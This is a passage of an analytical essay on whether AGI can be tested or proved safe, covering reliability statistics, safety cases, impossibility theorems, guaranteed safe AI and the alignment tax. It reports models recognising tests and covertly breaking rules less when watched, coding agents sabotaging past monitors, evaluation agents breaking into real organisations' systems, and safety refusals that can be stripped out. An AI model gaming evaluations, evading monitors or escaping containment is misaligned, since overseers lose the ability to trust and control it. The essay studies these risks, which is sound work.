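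The airline figure comes from the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, who puts the rate of fatal accidents in modern commercial aviation at about one in 16 million flights in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). Showing that an AI system fails no more often than that would take 3 × 16 million, or 48 million, trials without a failure. American air traffic controllers handle over 44,000 flights a day, according to *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. At that rate, 48 million flights is about three years of American air traffic.

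Even 48 million trials would probably not be enough. A system exactly as safe as an airliner would fail three times on average in that many trials, and would have only a 5% chance of no failures. If it failed once, the testers would need about 76 million trials to establish the same bound. Checking 48 million results at one minute each would also take one person 400 years of full-time work.

Airlines built up their safety record by carrying passengers. Barak notes that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly 100, and he doubts that AI developers have that long.

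A rate that sounds tiny can also produce many failures. If a chatbot answered a billion questions a day and failed once in 16 million, it would fail about 60 times a day. That might be fine if the failures were rude replies, but not if they were working recipes for nerve gas.

Better sampling can reduce the number of trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) observes that language models' failures follow patterns. Its method learns which questions tend to cause errors, tests those more heavily, and corrects for the oversampling. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, this cut the number of trials for one type of question by a factor of 156. The same reduction would bring 48 million trials down to about 308,000.

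But the method reduces the testing needed only for people who already know what the system is for, because the correction depends on how common each kind of question is in real use. Suppose hard questions make up 90% of a test and the testers believe they make up 1% of real use. They will count each failure on a hard question as 0.01/0.9, or one ninetieth, of a failure. If hard questions are really 5% of use, and nearly all the failures occur on them, the true failure rate will be about five times the estimate.

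### Why generality undermines the sample

The rule of three works only if the trials come from the conditions of actual use. Airlines meet this requirement fairly well, because next month's flights will be much like last month's. They also have a simple outcome to track, whether the plane landed safely. Barak points out that an AGI has no single outcome to track, because it can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

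Suppose an AGI completes 48 million trials of ordinary office work without a failure. After its release, customers find that it can also run chemical plants. This soon makes up 1% of its use, and it fails at it once in every 1,000 attempts. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 100,000, which is 160 times the upper bound of one in 16 million that testers calculated from the trials. Their calculation was correct, but for a different mix of tasks. Testers could rule out this problem for a program that only sorts invoices, because it can't run a chemical plant. But people want AGI precisely because it can take on work that nobody planned for.

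Failures cluster, so testing many variations of a safe prompt reveals little about a dangerous one that nobody thought to try. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment in which several models received each prompt three times. Researchers saw no failures in 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model, while a small group of combinations produced most of the failures.

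Asking each question only once isn't reliable either, since models answer partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with 20 settings for each prompt. A single run differed from the majority verdict for about 7.5% of prompts. Testers therefore need many questions and several attempts at each one.

Attackers make the problem worse because they don't pick questions at random. If a trick works once in 10,000 attempts, somebody who tries it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Companies also replace their models every few months, and 48 million clean trials of the old model don't count towards the new one.

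Some products behave differently during tests. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have exposed the excess emissions, because the software would have detected those tests too.

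Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In tests, the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness made covert behaviour less common. They couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

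This is a direct problem for the calculation, because a clean record on tests that a model recognises is evidence only about its behaviour in situations it identifies as tests. Developers can build more realistic tests, which would help. But a system with broader knowledge of the world is also likely to have more information about how companies test AI, so the tests would have to keep improving as the models do.

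### Computers, electricity and people

Most people are happy to have electricity in their homes, even though it has no single purpose and nobody certifies it as safe for everything. An electrician checks that a socket can carry a certain current, and a fuse cuts the power if an appliance draws too much, whether it's a toaster or a drill. Engineers can therefore test some things against a stated limit without knowing exactly what people will use them for. This leaves a gap in Gebru and Torres's argument.

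For an AI system, the equivalent of a fuse would be a limit on access. Engineers don't need to know what work a system will do to test whether it can send money or connect to the internet. But a fuse protects people because an overload always produces too much current, and no instrument measures the harm in a page of text, where bad legal advice has the same format as good advice.

Computers are a closer comparison. A manufacturer doesn't promise that a computer is safe for every purpose, but a company that builds one into a radiation machine has to show that the machine is safe. The comparison supports the idea that a safety test needs a stated use. It also suggests that Gebru and Torres's recommendation is too strong, because a rule against building anything without a well-defined job would have prohibited the general-purpose computer.

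An engineer can read the instructions that a conventional program follows, even if she sometimes misses a mistake, as AECL's engineers did. An AI model's behaviour, however, comes from its training. A company that builds a medical device around a model gets all of that behaviour, including parts that nobody chose or knows about.

Human beings are general too, and employers hire them without testing them on every task. A driving test lasts less than an hour and can qualify someone to drive for decades. Such a short test is enough because examiners already know a great deal about people. Someone who stops for pedestrians during the test almost certainly knows to stop for a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems, which can do very well on a test and then fail at something any human candidate would find easy.

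Society also controls human professionals through codes of conduct, and Barak wants AI systems to follow a similar code, a detailed specification of what they may and may not do, whatever the task. Where the specification is unclear, they should do what ordinary people, such as the members of a jury, would consider reasonable. Such a specification would let testers define failure without giving the system a single purpose. For example, they could check whether it kept secrets in every job they gave it.

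*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* jokes that almost nobody in AGI alignment calls for writing the specification. Barak does call for one, and he wants systems to follow it as reliably as the stakes require, but he says nobody yet knows how to achieve this. A specification also wouldn't give testers a representative sample of future tasks.

### Testing for named dangers

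Developers of the most advanced models test for a list of especially dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, rather than trying to test every use. This avoids much of Gebru and Torres's objection, because whether a model can do a specific thing is a well-defined question. If a model really can't help make a weapon, it can't do so in any context, so testers don't need a list of its uses.

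A test that finds a dangerous capability shows that the system has it, but a test that finds none is weaker evidence that the capability is absent. The testers might have missed the instructions or tools that would reveal it, and some user might find them later. The tests also cover only the dangers that somebody thought to include.

The approach becomes less useful as systems improve. An AGI that matched experts at most cognitive tasks could presumably do many of the dangerous things too. Its developers would then need some other reason to call it safe.

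Even measuring what a system can do is becoming difficult. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It could therefore give only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Longer tasks would fix this for a while, but they are slow to prepare, because somebody has to spend a month on a task to find out that it takes an expert a month.

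Narayanan and Kapoor see a more modest role for "red teaming", in which testers try to get a model to do harm. They think it isn't useful for finding out whether people could misuse a model, because people can misuse any model. But it can give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others have time to prepare. They would rather have outsiders lead the work, because a developer that finds its model can help hackers may have to admit this and release the model anyway.

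### Safety cases

Counting trials without a failure is only one of the methods of reliability engineering. Aircraft manufacturers work out how often a new model's parts fail and combine the figures with other evidence, rather than flying the model for a billion hours before they sell it. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), whose author worked in refining and chemicals, describes the discipline as combining statistics with the investigation of accidents and near misses, failure analysis and long-term maintenance planning.

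A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that AI developers could make. They could argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that their controls would prevent one, or that the system can be trusted even though it is able to cause one. For systems too advanced for people to judge, they might rely on the opinion of credible AI advisers.

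Splitting a safety claim into parts can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to test it. Suppose the developers of a coding agent want to show that it commits undetected sabotage less than once in a million tasks. Testing this directly would take three million clean trials. But if they can show that the agent attempts sabotage less than once in 1,000 tasks, and that a monitor misses less than one attempt in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. Testing each part takes only about 3,000 clean trials (or a few more, to keep the overall confidence at 95%).

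The multiplication is correct, but the safety case depends on the quality of the tests behind each number. The developers would probably have to measure the monitor's performance on sabotage they had staged themselves. If the agent's own attempts were subtler, the monitor would miss more of them. The agent might also behave better during the 3,000 trials than afterwards, if it recognised them as tests.

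Some AI control researchers think a safety case could reduce the risk to about 1–5% for systems that are very powerful, but not arbitrarily so, and whose inner workings people don't understand. They find this level of risk horrifying and think it might be worth accepting only in an emergency, such as an impending war.

### Releasing a system in stages

The staged releases that OpenAI and Google DeepMind favour would also let developers build up a sample of real use gradually.

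Suppose a system handles 1,000 tasks without a failure, and its developers then give it ten times as many. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 1,000, so they could reasonably see up to 30 failures in the next 10,000 tasks. If there are none, the following 100,000 tasks could again bring up to 30. Each stage without a failure lowers the upper bound on the failure rate, but the developers must still be prepared for the same number of failures in the next stage. That would be tolerable if the failures were customer complaints, but not if even one could be an irreversible catastrophe.

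Monitoring a system in use has some advantages over testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps at an actual attack, while a model has to judge each request as it arrives. Barak considers detection even more important than prevention for the most dangerous uses, because a determined criminal who is refused will look for help elsewhere.

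But staged release protects the public only if a system stays contained until the first stage. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations during evaluations. Korzekwa (2023) had already complained, in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, that many proposed policies failed to confront the realities of creating powerful AI safely. Rules for toasters can concentrate on sale because a toaster that fails its safety test harms nobody outside the laboratory. Powerful AI can harm people outside the laboratory during testing, so its developers need a good argument for safety before the tests begin.

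### Which premise survives?

Gebru and Torres are right that a safety claim needs a stated use and environment, or at least a stated limit on what the system can do. The most convincing replies provide one of these. A safety case begins with a use, a fuse enforces a limit, and a test for a named danger narrows the general question to a specific one.

The claim that AGI has no stated use is true of the system itself but not of every deployment. A hospital could use an AGI only to draft letters to patients, with a doctor checking each letter before it goes out. Testers could then collect typical cases and count the errors, as they would for the pneumonia program. The conclusion that nobody can properly test an AGI is right if "safe" means safe for anything people might do with it, which "our AGI will be safe" seems to imply, but it is too strong for a particular job with particular limits.

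Whether developers should build only well-scoped systems depends largely on whether anyone can keep a general system within its scope. An AGI that a hospital uses to write letters could still write malicious software, and somebody could hide an instruction to do so in a patient's records. A program that could only fill in letters might produce a bad letter, but it couldn't attack the hospital's network. The hospital would therefore have to test both the AGI's letters and the barriers that keep it from doing anything else.

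## Do impossibility proofs rule out a safe AGI?

Testing a system always leaves some doubt about how it will behave next. A proof seems to remove that doubt, so some researchers hope to prove that an AGI is safe before anyone uses it. Others have tried to prove that such a proof is impossible. Most of these attempts build on the halting problem, which goes back to work by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1936.

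No program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that obtains the prediction about itself and does the opposite, running forever if it is predicted to stop and stopping if it is predicted to run forever. The prediction would be wrong in both cases.

### Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use a similar trick to show that no AI system can combine three properties:

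- *Accuracy*: the system never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer any question.
- *Trust*: people assume that the system is accurate. This is a fact about the people, who could be mistaken.
- *Human-level reasoning*: the system always matches or exceeds human capability. If people can prove the answer to a problem, the system must be able to solve it too.

The main proof is about a system, A, that reports whether computer programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they stop on every input. A can also output "don't know". A *trace* is a complete step-by-step record of A's computation.

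Panigrahy and Sharan then construct a program, G, that refers to A. Its input consists of a program, P, and something that claims to be a trace, T. G does the following:

1. Check whether T is a correct record of A examining P and concluding that P is well-behaved.
2. If it isn't, output 0 and stop.
3. If it is, run P on the input (P, T), and output a different answer from the one P gives, for example by adding 1.

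If A is accurate, G stops on every input. The check in step 1 always finishes, because T has a finite length and each line either follows from the one before or doesn't. If the check fails, G stops immediately. If the check succeeds, A has concluded that P is well-behaved. Since A is accurate, P will stop, and then G adds 1 and stops.

But A can't report that G is well-behaved. Suppose it did, and call the record of its working T*. Somebody could then run G on the input (G, T*). The check would succeed, so G would have to run itself on that same input and add 1 to the result:

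G(G, T*) = G(G, T*) + 1

No number satisfies this equation. In practice, G would keep calling itself and never stop, so A's report would be false, which is impossible if A is accurate. It would also be false to report that G is badly behaved, so A has to abstain.

But people who trust A assume that it is accurate, and from that they can prove in a few lines that G is well-behaved. They have solved a problem that A can't, so A falls short of human-level reasoning.

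A's inability to use the same few lines doesn't necessarily make it less intelligent than those who can. Consider the sentence "Maria will never assert this sentence." If Maria asserts it, it becomes false. Her friends, who trust her never to say anything false, can work out that she won't assert it and that it is therefore true. This doesn't make Maria less intelligent than her friends. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley used a sentence of this kind against J. R. Lucas, who had argued from Kurt Gödel's work in logic that human minds are not machines.

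People's advantage over A is similar. A could prove that G is well-behaved if A is accurate. People can conclude that G is well-behaved only because they assume A is accurate, and if that assumption is wrong, their conclusion may be wrong too. A second AI system that trusted A could reach the same conclusion. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that this doesn't remove the problem, because somebody could write a new version of G to defeat the second system.

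### Time limits, harmful programs and probabilities

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit of T steps, because a result about programs that run forever might seem irrelevant to real computers. The program queries A about whether the program itself will stop within the limit. If A answers "no", the program stops at once, and otherwise it runs forever. An accurate A can't answer "no" much before the limit, because the program would then stop in time and make the answer false. But people who trust A can see immediately that the program won't stop in time. If the limit were 10¹⁸ steps and the computer ran a billion steps a second, A would have to abstain for about 32 years. The same construction yields problems in planning and in finding a route through a network, both standard AI tasks.

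Another version is closer to safety. Someone lists certain states as harmful, and a program is harmless if it never enters them. The awkward program asks A whether it is harmless and enters a harmful state only if A answers "yes". An accurate A can't answer "yes", so the program is in fact harmless, but A can never certify it. (This version assumes that A always finishes its work and doesn't enter a harmful state itself.)

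A natural response is to require less than perfect accuracy. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that answers partly at random and only has to be roughly *calibrated*. If it answers "halts" with probability *p*, the chance that the program halts must be within 0.25 of *p*. They then describe a program that repeatedly queries the system about whether that same program halts. If it estimates that the system answers "halts" more than half the time, it runs forever. Otherwise, it halts.

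If the system answers "halts" 80% of the time, the program detects this and runs forever in at least 99% of cases. It therefore halts at most 1% of the time, but calibration requires at least 55%. If the system answers "halts" 20% of the time, the program halts in at least 99% of cases, but calibration allows at most 45%. If the rate is exactly 50%, the program can't determine whether it is above or below 50%, so it usually keeps querying the system forever. It then halts at most 10% of the time, which is also outside the permitted range. The system can therefore never answer "halts", even though the program then halts at least 99% of the time.

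Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system must always abstain. As worded, their definition also seems to allow it to answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time, but those answers would be useless.

### Why the title changed

In the first version of their paper, from September 2025, Panigrahy and Sharan wrote about "safe, trusted AGI". They used "safety" for what they now call "accuracy". In the current version, which appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 symposium on responsible computing, they write about "accurate, trusted, human-level reasoning". One of the proofs still contains the phrase "calibration safe".

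The new wording is a large concession, because never making a false claim is not enough to avoid harm. A truthful system could give a terrorist a recipe for nerve gas. An AI agent could delete a hospital's records without claiming anything. Even abstaining can be dangerous, for example when a collision alarm can't determine whether there is a lorry ahead.

Accuracy isn't necessary for safety either. A history tutor that gets the date of a battle wrong will rarely hurt anyone. A program that occasionally misses a case of pneumonia may be safe enough if a doctor also looks at every X-ray.

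Dropping "AGI" was just as important. The theorem is about a system that *always* matches or exceeds people, but the usual definitions of AGI require much less. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the machine with a well-educated adult, and their ten domains don't include problems about programs that refer to the machine. A system could answer "don't know" about G and still score 100%.

Panigrahy and Sharan write that an accurate, trusted system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and they don't claim that people are better reasoners in general. They tentatively suggest that general-purpose systems could encounter self-referring problems in practice. That is plausible, since companies already use AI models to review software that calls AI models, and an attacker could write such software to confuse the reviewer. But a reviewer that answers "don't know" has done nothing unsafe,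 and the company can then refuse to run the software.

### Rice's theorem and alignment

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result about halting to every non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is semantic if it concerns a program's behaviour rather than how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that, for any such property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it, a result now called Rice's theorem.

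To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program would ever launch a missile. For any program X that has no access to missiles, we could write a new program that runs X and launches a missile when X finishes. The new program launches a missile if and only if X finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Several researchers have applied results of this kind to AI. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and can't do, to argue that nobody could strictly guarantee that a superintelligence would stay contained. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) used Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, if alignment means that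 its outputs satisfy some non-trivial test. But they also pointed out that developers could avoid this problem by starting with a finite set of operations that they have proved to be aligned, and building only AI systems whose alignment follows from those operations.

A preprint from June 2026 attempts to close off that escape and to prove that a safe AGI is unverifiable. Its main result is a conflict between three things that people might want from a method of checking AI systems:

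- *Soundness*: it never certifies an unsafe system.
- *Completeness*: it certifies every safe system.
- *Tractability*: it finishes in polynomial time, meaning that the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

If a system can receive unlimited inputs, Rice's theorem prevents any algorithm from being both sound and complete. But a real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle examine every state the computer might enter. The preprint gives two replies. First, the search could take impossibly long, as with chess, a finite game with about 10⁴⁴ positions. Second, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, which is an obstacle to any certificate meant to cover every possible finite machine.

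The preprint then argues that if a system modifies itself, no algorithm can determine from its current safety whether it will still be safe after its next modification. Using another AGI as a supervisor wouldn't help, on this view, because the supervisor would need a supervisor of its own, and so on forever. The preprint concludes that only narrow AI can have a permanent certificate of safety.

### Problems with the June 2026 preprint

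The preprint is only a few months old, and no one seems to have published a reply. The classical theorems it relies on are sound, but some of its conclusions go beyond what it proves.

The three-way conflict is real, but a developer can avoid it by giving up completeness, which means accepting a checker that rejects some safe systems. A building inspector who rejects every bridge whose safety the engineers can't demonstrate will reject some safe bridges, but this matters little because a city needs only a few. Likewise, a laboratory needs to certify only one safe AGI. The conflict would be much more serious if a sound checker had to reject every safe, useful AGI, but the preprint doesn't prove this.

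The claim about self-modification has a worse problem, which can be seen in the preprint's own example. The desired property there is that a system gives an output for every input, and the modification deletes every output except the one for the input 0. Any system with this property is certain to lose it at the next step, so anyone who knows that the system has it now can predict the outcome. The theorem remains true only because it also covers systems for which nobody knows whether the property holds now. All the difficulty in this example comes from finding out whether the system had the property in the first place, which is the difficulty that Rice's theorem already describes.

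For some other kinds of self-modification, nobody can predict the next step in general, even knowing that the system is safe now. A corrected claim would therefore cover some rules of self-modification but not all. The theorem also assumes that the rule turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. It doesn't apply if developers allow only changes they have proved harmless, as the preprint acknowledges.

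The preprint's conclusion about narrow AI depends on an unusual use of "narrow", which covers any system whose behaviour has stopped changing. If a laboratory built an AGI that could practise law, medicine and engineering, then froze its code, the result would count as narrow. Voss and Jovanović might accept that, because they require an AGI to learn in real time, but most people would find it very odd. Some systems that never stop changing are also easy to certify. For example, a program that adds one more exclamation mark to its greeting every morning behaves differently each day, but anyone who reads its code can prove that it will never launch a missile.

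The preprint also proves that a system can pass every stage of a checking scheme while violating the property all along. The proof constructs a system that behaves well on exactly the inputs the checker will examine and badly on all the others, much as some Volkswagen cars met emissions limits only when they were being tested. This is a good warning about testing, but it doesn't apply to a checker that reads the code, which can reason about all inputs without trying each one. In the same way, a line of algebra proves that *x* + *x* is even for every whole number *x*.

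The preprint also makes smaller errors. For example, it claims that some checks need at least exponential time, on the standard assumption that P and PSPACE (two classes of computational problem) are different. That assumption rules out only polynomial time, and many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. The preprint is more convincing when it acknowledges that none of its results show that self-modifying systems are actually unsafe.

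### What worst cases show about ordinary ones

These theorems all describe the worst case, which can be very different from the usual one. For example, no program can shorten every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones, but compression still works on ordinary text and photographs because they are full of patterns. Similarly, a checker that fails on some strange programs might work well on the ones developers write.

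This reply is weaker when somebody is looking for the worst case, as attackers do. A misaligned AGI might also write software its checkers couldn't follow, if that helped it hide something. Developers could refuse to run code they can't verify, but they would have to keep refusing even when the code was useful and a competitor was less careful.

Engineers can also choose what to check. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Rice's theorem didn't prevent this, because they were checking one program, not every possible program. They had written its roughly 8,700 lines of code with the proof in mind, and the proof still took about 20 person-years. Today's most capable AI models have many billions of parameters that no human wrote, and nobody designed the models to be easy to check. This is a much more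 immediate obstacle to proving an AGI safe than computability theory.

Melo and colleagues avoid the theorem in the same way as the seL4 team, by building systems whose good properties follow from their construction. In the title of the later published version, they credit "machines that halt" with resolving the undecidability of alignment. But a program that is guaranteed to halt can still be unsafe. The ten-line program that launches nuclear missiles after a false alarm could launch them and halt within a second.

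If a system always halts and its inputs have a maximum length, developers could in principle check its response to every input. But even a limit of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, allows roughly 10³⁰¹ inputs, too many to check individually. Developers would still have to prove how the system responds to whole groups of inputs, which requires a system whose structure they understand. Aligned parts can also combine into something harmful, just as an innocent email and an ordinary web page can together make a fraud.

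People and institutions are subject to similar limits. No bank has a procedure that can determine with certainty whether any given applicant will ever steal. Banks manage by limiting what each employee can do, checking the accounts and buying insurance. Undecidability alone therefore doesn't make AGI unacceptable, since the same reasoning would rule out hiring bank clerks. But the risks may not be similar, because an AGI might be able to make many copies of itself, which a dishonest clerk can't do.

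The most basic objection is that safety, as engineers define it, never required certainty. The risk that these theorems leave open could be one in a billion or very large, and the theorems provide no way to tell which. ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible* covers similar arguments, but its headline calls only perfect alignment impossible and adds that this "might be fine". Soares doesn't ask for proof, so he could accept every theorem in this area and still keep his 50% bar.

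### Informal arguments that control is impossible

Some writers think AGI is uncontrollable for reasons that go beyond any one theorem. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) collects arguments from several disciplines that people can't fully control advanced AI. He is right that nobody has formally proved that control is possible, and this is a fair reason for caution. But it isn't evidence that control is impossible, because people often do things before anyone has proved that they can.

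"Full" control is also a very demanding standard. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. By that definition, nobody has complete control of a horse or a child. Haider may well be right that complete control of an AGI is unattainable, but an acceptable level of risk doesn't require it.

Being unable to predict an AGI's actions matters less than it sounds, because an outcome is sometimes much easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. An amateur who plays the world chess champion can't predict her moves but can predict that she will win. This weakens the common argument that we can't know whether a machine more intelligent than us will do harm, because we would have to be equally intelligent to predict what it will do. However, we expect the champion to win because we know what she is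 trying to do and have seen her do it many times. The difficulty with AGI is that nobody yet has good grounds for predicting that the outcome will be safe.

The forum post *The Control Problem* presents Forrest Landry's argument that AGI can't stay safe in the long run, whatever goals it starts with. He reasons that machines able to maintain and reproduce themselves would gradually change in ways that helped them persist. They would reshape their surroundings to suit their own materials, which need very different conditions from those human bodies need. Landry has compared an AGI that benefits everybody for all time to a perpetual motion machine. One reader who disagreed accepted that it would be hard to keep containing an increasingly intelligent AI, but thought alignment was different, because an AI that wanted to keep the planet habitable would also be working on the problem.

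A supporter of Landry's argument adds that engineers remember the problems they solved and forget the ones that turned out to be impossible, such as squaring the circle. The mathematician Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that no one can construct a square with exactly the area of a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. But anyone who needs such a square can draw one accurate to the width of a pencil line. Even a small success at perpetual motion, by contrast, would break the laws of physics. Landry would need an equivalent law to show that safe AGI is more like perpetual motion.

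Landry doesn't have a mathematical proof yet. His supporter has said that the argument uses its own formal notation and isn't a mathematical proof, and that Landry was working with the researcher Anders Sandberg on a mathematical model. Some readers who tried to follow the notation gave up because they couldn't find out what its terms meant.

The emphasis on the long run does raise a real difficulty, because a risk that seems tolerable for one year can become intolerable if it never goes away. If an AGI has a constant 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of one within 1,000 years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But the risk needn't be constant. If it began at 0.1% and halved every year, the total would stay below 0.2% forever. Whether the risk would fall depends on how well people, and perhaps the AGI itself, learned from experience, which no argument about computation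 can settle.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion and want to build AI whose safety people *can* prove. Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* brings together several proposals of this kind. Each has three parts: a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world; a *safety specification*, which states what effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces a proof that, if the world model is correct, the AI meets the specification. The proof can also set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out entirely.

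Suppose an AGI manages a city's reservoirs. The world model describes how rain, rivers and open gates change the water levels. The specification requires that no dam ever overflows. Before the AGI opens a gate, it must prove that this will keep every level within its limits, and a small separate program checks the proof. If the AGI can't produce a proof, the gate stays shut, or the system follows a simple plan that engineers have already verified.

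This design is an answer to the claim that only another AGI could supervise an AGI. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a computer can check each line of a formal proof mechanically. Nobody needs to understand how the AGI works, provided that it can affect the world only through actions that pass the check. The design sacrifices completeness, because the checker will sometimes block a harmless action for lack of a proof.

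A bigger worry is that the proof is about the model, not the real reservoirs. AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors, and correct arithmetic couldn't make up for that omission. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as described. In 2018 researchers revealed that many processors leaked secrets through tiny differences in timing, which the main proof didn't cover.

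A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a proof guarantees that the chance of disaster is at most one in a million if the world model is right. The developers think there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the chance of disaster is 10%. The total is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

or one in 1,000, a thousand times the guaranteed figure. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the model. An even better proof would make practically no difference, while halving the chance of a bad model would nearly halve the risk.

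In the discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one defender of the approach replied that the world model only has to predict the variables that matter for the specification, across the range of outputs the AI might produce. He argued that it doesn't need to predict as well as the AI does, and that people needn't build it by hand. He accepted that this kind of modelling would probably be hard, but not that it was necessarily unworkable.

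For the reservoirs, he may well be right. Engineers have studied the flow of water for centuries, and the AGI can only open and close gates. The model would be much harder to specify if the AGI advised a government or designed a new drug. The relevant variables might include how voters will react, or what a molecule does in the human body after 20 years. Somebody would also have to write down what counts as harm. Sceptics of formal verification therefore doubt that it will soon provide strong guarantees against the major threats from AI. Restricting an AGI to areas where people have good models would make the guarantee easier to obtain, but the AGI could then do fewer things, and those are the areas where generality matters least.

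### The safe AGI that the proofs exclude

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | An algorithm that correctly sorts every possible program into safe and unsafe | A proof that one particular program is safe, or a checker that rejects some safe programs |
| Panigrahy and Sharan | A system that is accurate, that people assume is accurate, and that can solve everything those people can | An AGI that sometimes makes mistakes or answers "don't know" |
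| The June 2026 preprint, corrected | An algorithm that always predicts whether a system will stay safe, for some rules of self-modification | An AGI that stays fixed, or that changes only in ways somebody has proved to be harmless |

Of the three results, only Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem shows that a goal is inconsistent. It rules out an oracle that is never wrong, that people can rely on never being wrong, and that never has to abstain on a question they can answer. The other two results rule out a verification method that works for every system. A safe AGI needs neither the oracle nor the universal method. Its developers would need good evidence that one system, with known limits on what it can do, carries a tolerable risk. No theorem rules that out, but nobody knows how to prove that the large trained models of 2026 meet this standard.

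## Can safety and general capability be developed together?

Even if safe AGI is possible, developers could fail to build it because every step towards safety made their systems less capable, or because every gain in capability undid some of the safety work. In either case, the two aims would conflict. A milder possibility is that safety and capability only compete for the same staff, computers and time. More time and money would solve that shortage, but they would not resolve a conflict between the aims themselves.

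### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the capability that a system loses when its developers make it safer. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a subtraction:

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

If a model solves 700 of 1,000 maths problems before the training and 650 afterwards, the tax is 5 percentage points. If it solves 710 afterwards, the tax is negative, and the developers have improved both safety and capability.

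Early evidence came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind people prefer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. But Anthropic's researchers found in 2022 that it lowered their small models' scores and raised their larger models' scores on some tests.

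The tax has been much higher for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training models to reason made them more willing to help with harmful requests, and further training to restore their safety made them worse at reasoning. Safety training on a set of examples called DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by 15.16 points in one model and 14.64 in another. A different set, SafeChain, harmed reasoning less but also restored less safety.

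This apparent conflict may come from the choice of training examples. Developers usually take these from another model or from human writers, whose reasoning differs from that of the model being trained. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests rewriting the examples in the model's own style before training. Compared with ordinary training, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with DirectRefusal, and the models were still about as safe. Models lost more reasoning ability when the original examples were further from their own style. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) proposes selecting moderately difficult examples and rewarding answers that a program can check, and claims that this improves safety without reducing general capability.

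Researchers disagree about whether safety training must reduce performance. The 2025 survey's definition of the tax says that safety training will "inevitably" sacrifice performance, and the survey notes that a slight loss remained even after the best remedies of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, finds that the studies measure different things and don't justify assuming an unavoidable loss. The later survey has the better case, because a single method that avoids the loss would refute "inevitably". Still, a model that keeps its scores on a few maths tests may have lost abilities those tests don't measure.

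Safety training that barely reduces general capability can also be shallow. *EvalSafetyGap* describes evidence that, in some models, safety training changes refusals more than knowledge, and that refusal depends partly on a few identifiable components. If so, developers can add refusals with little loss of reasoning ability, but somebody else may be able to remove them just as easily.

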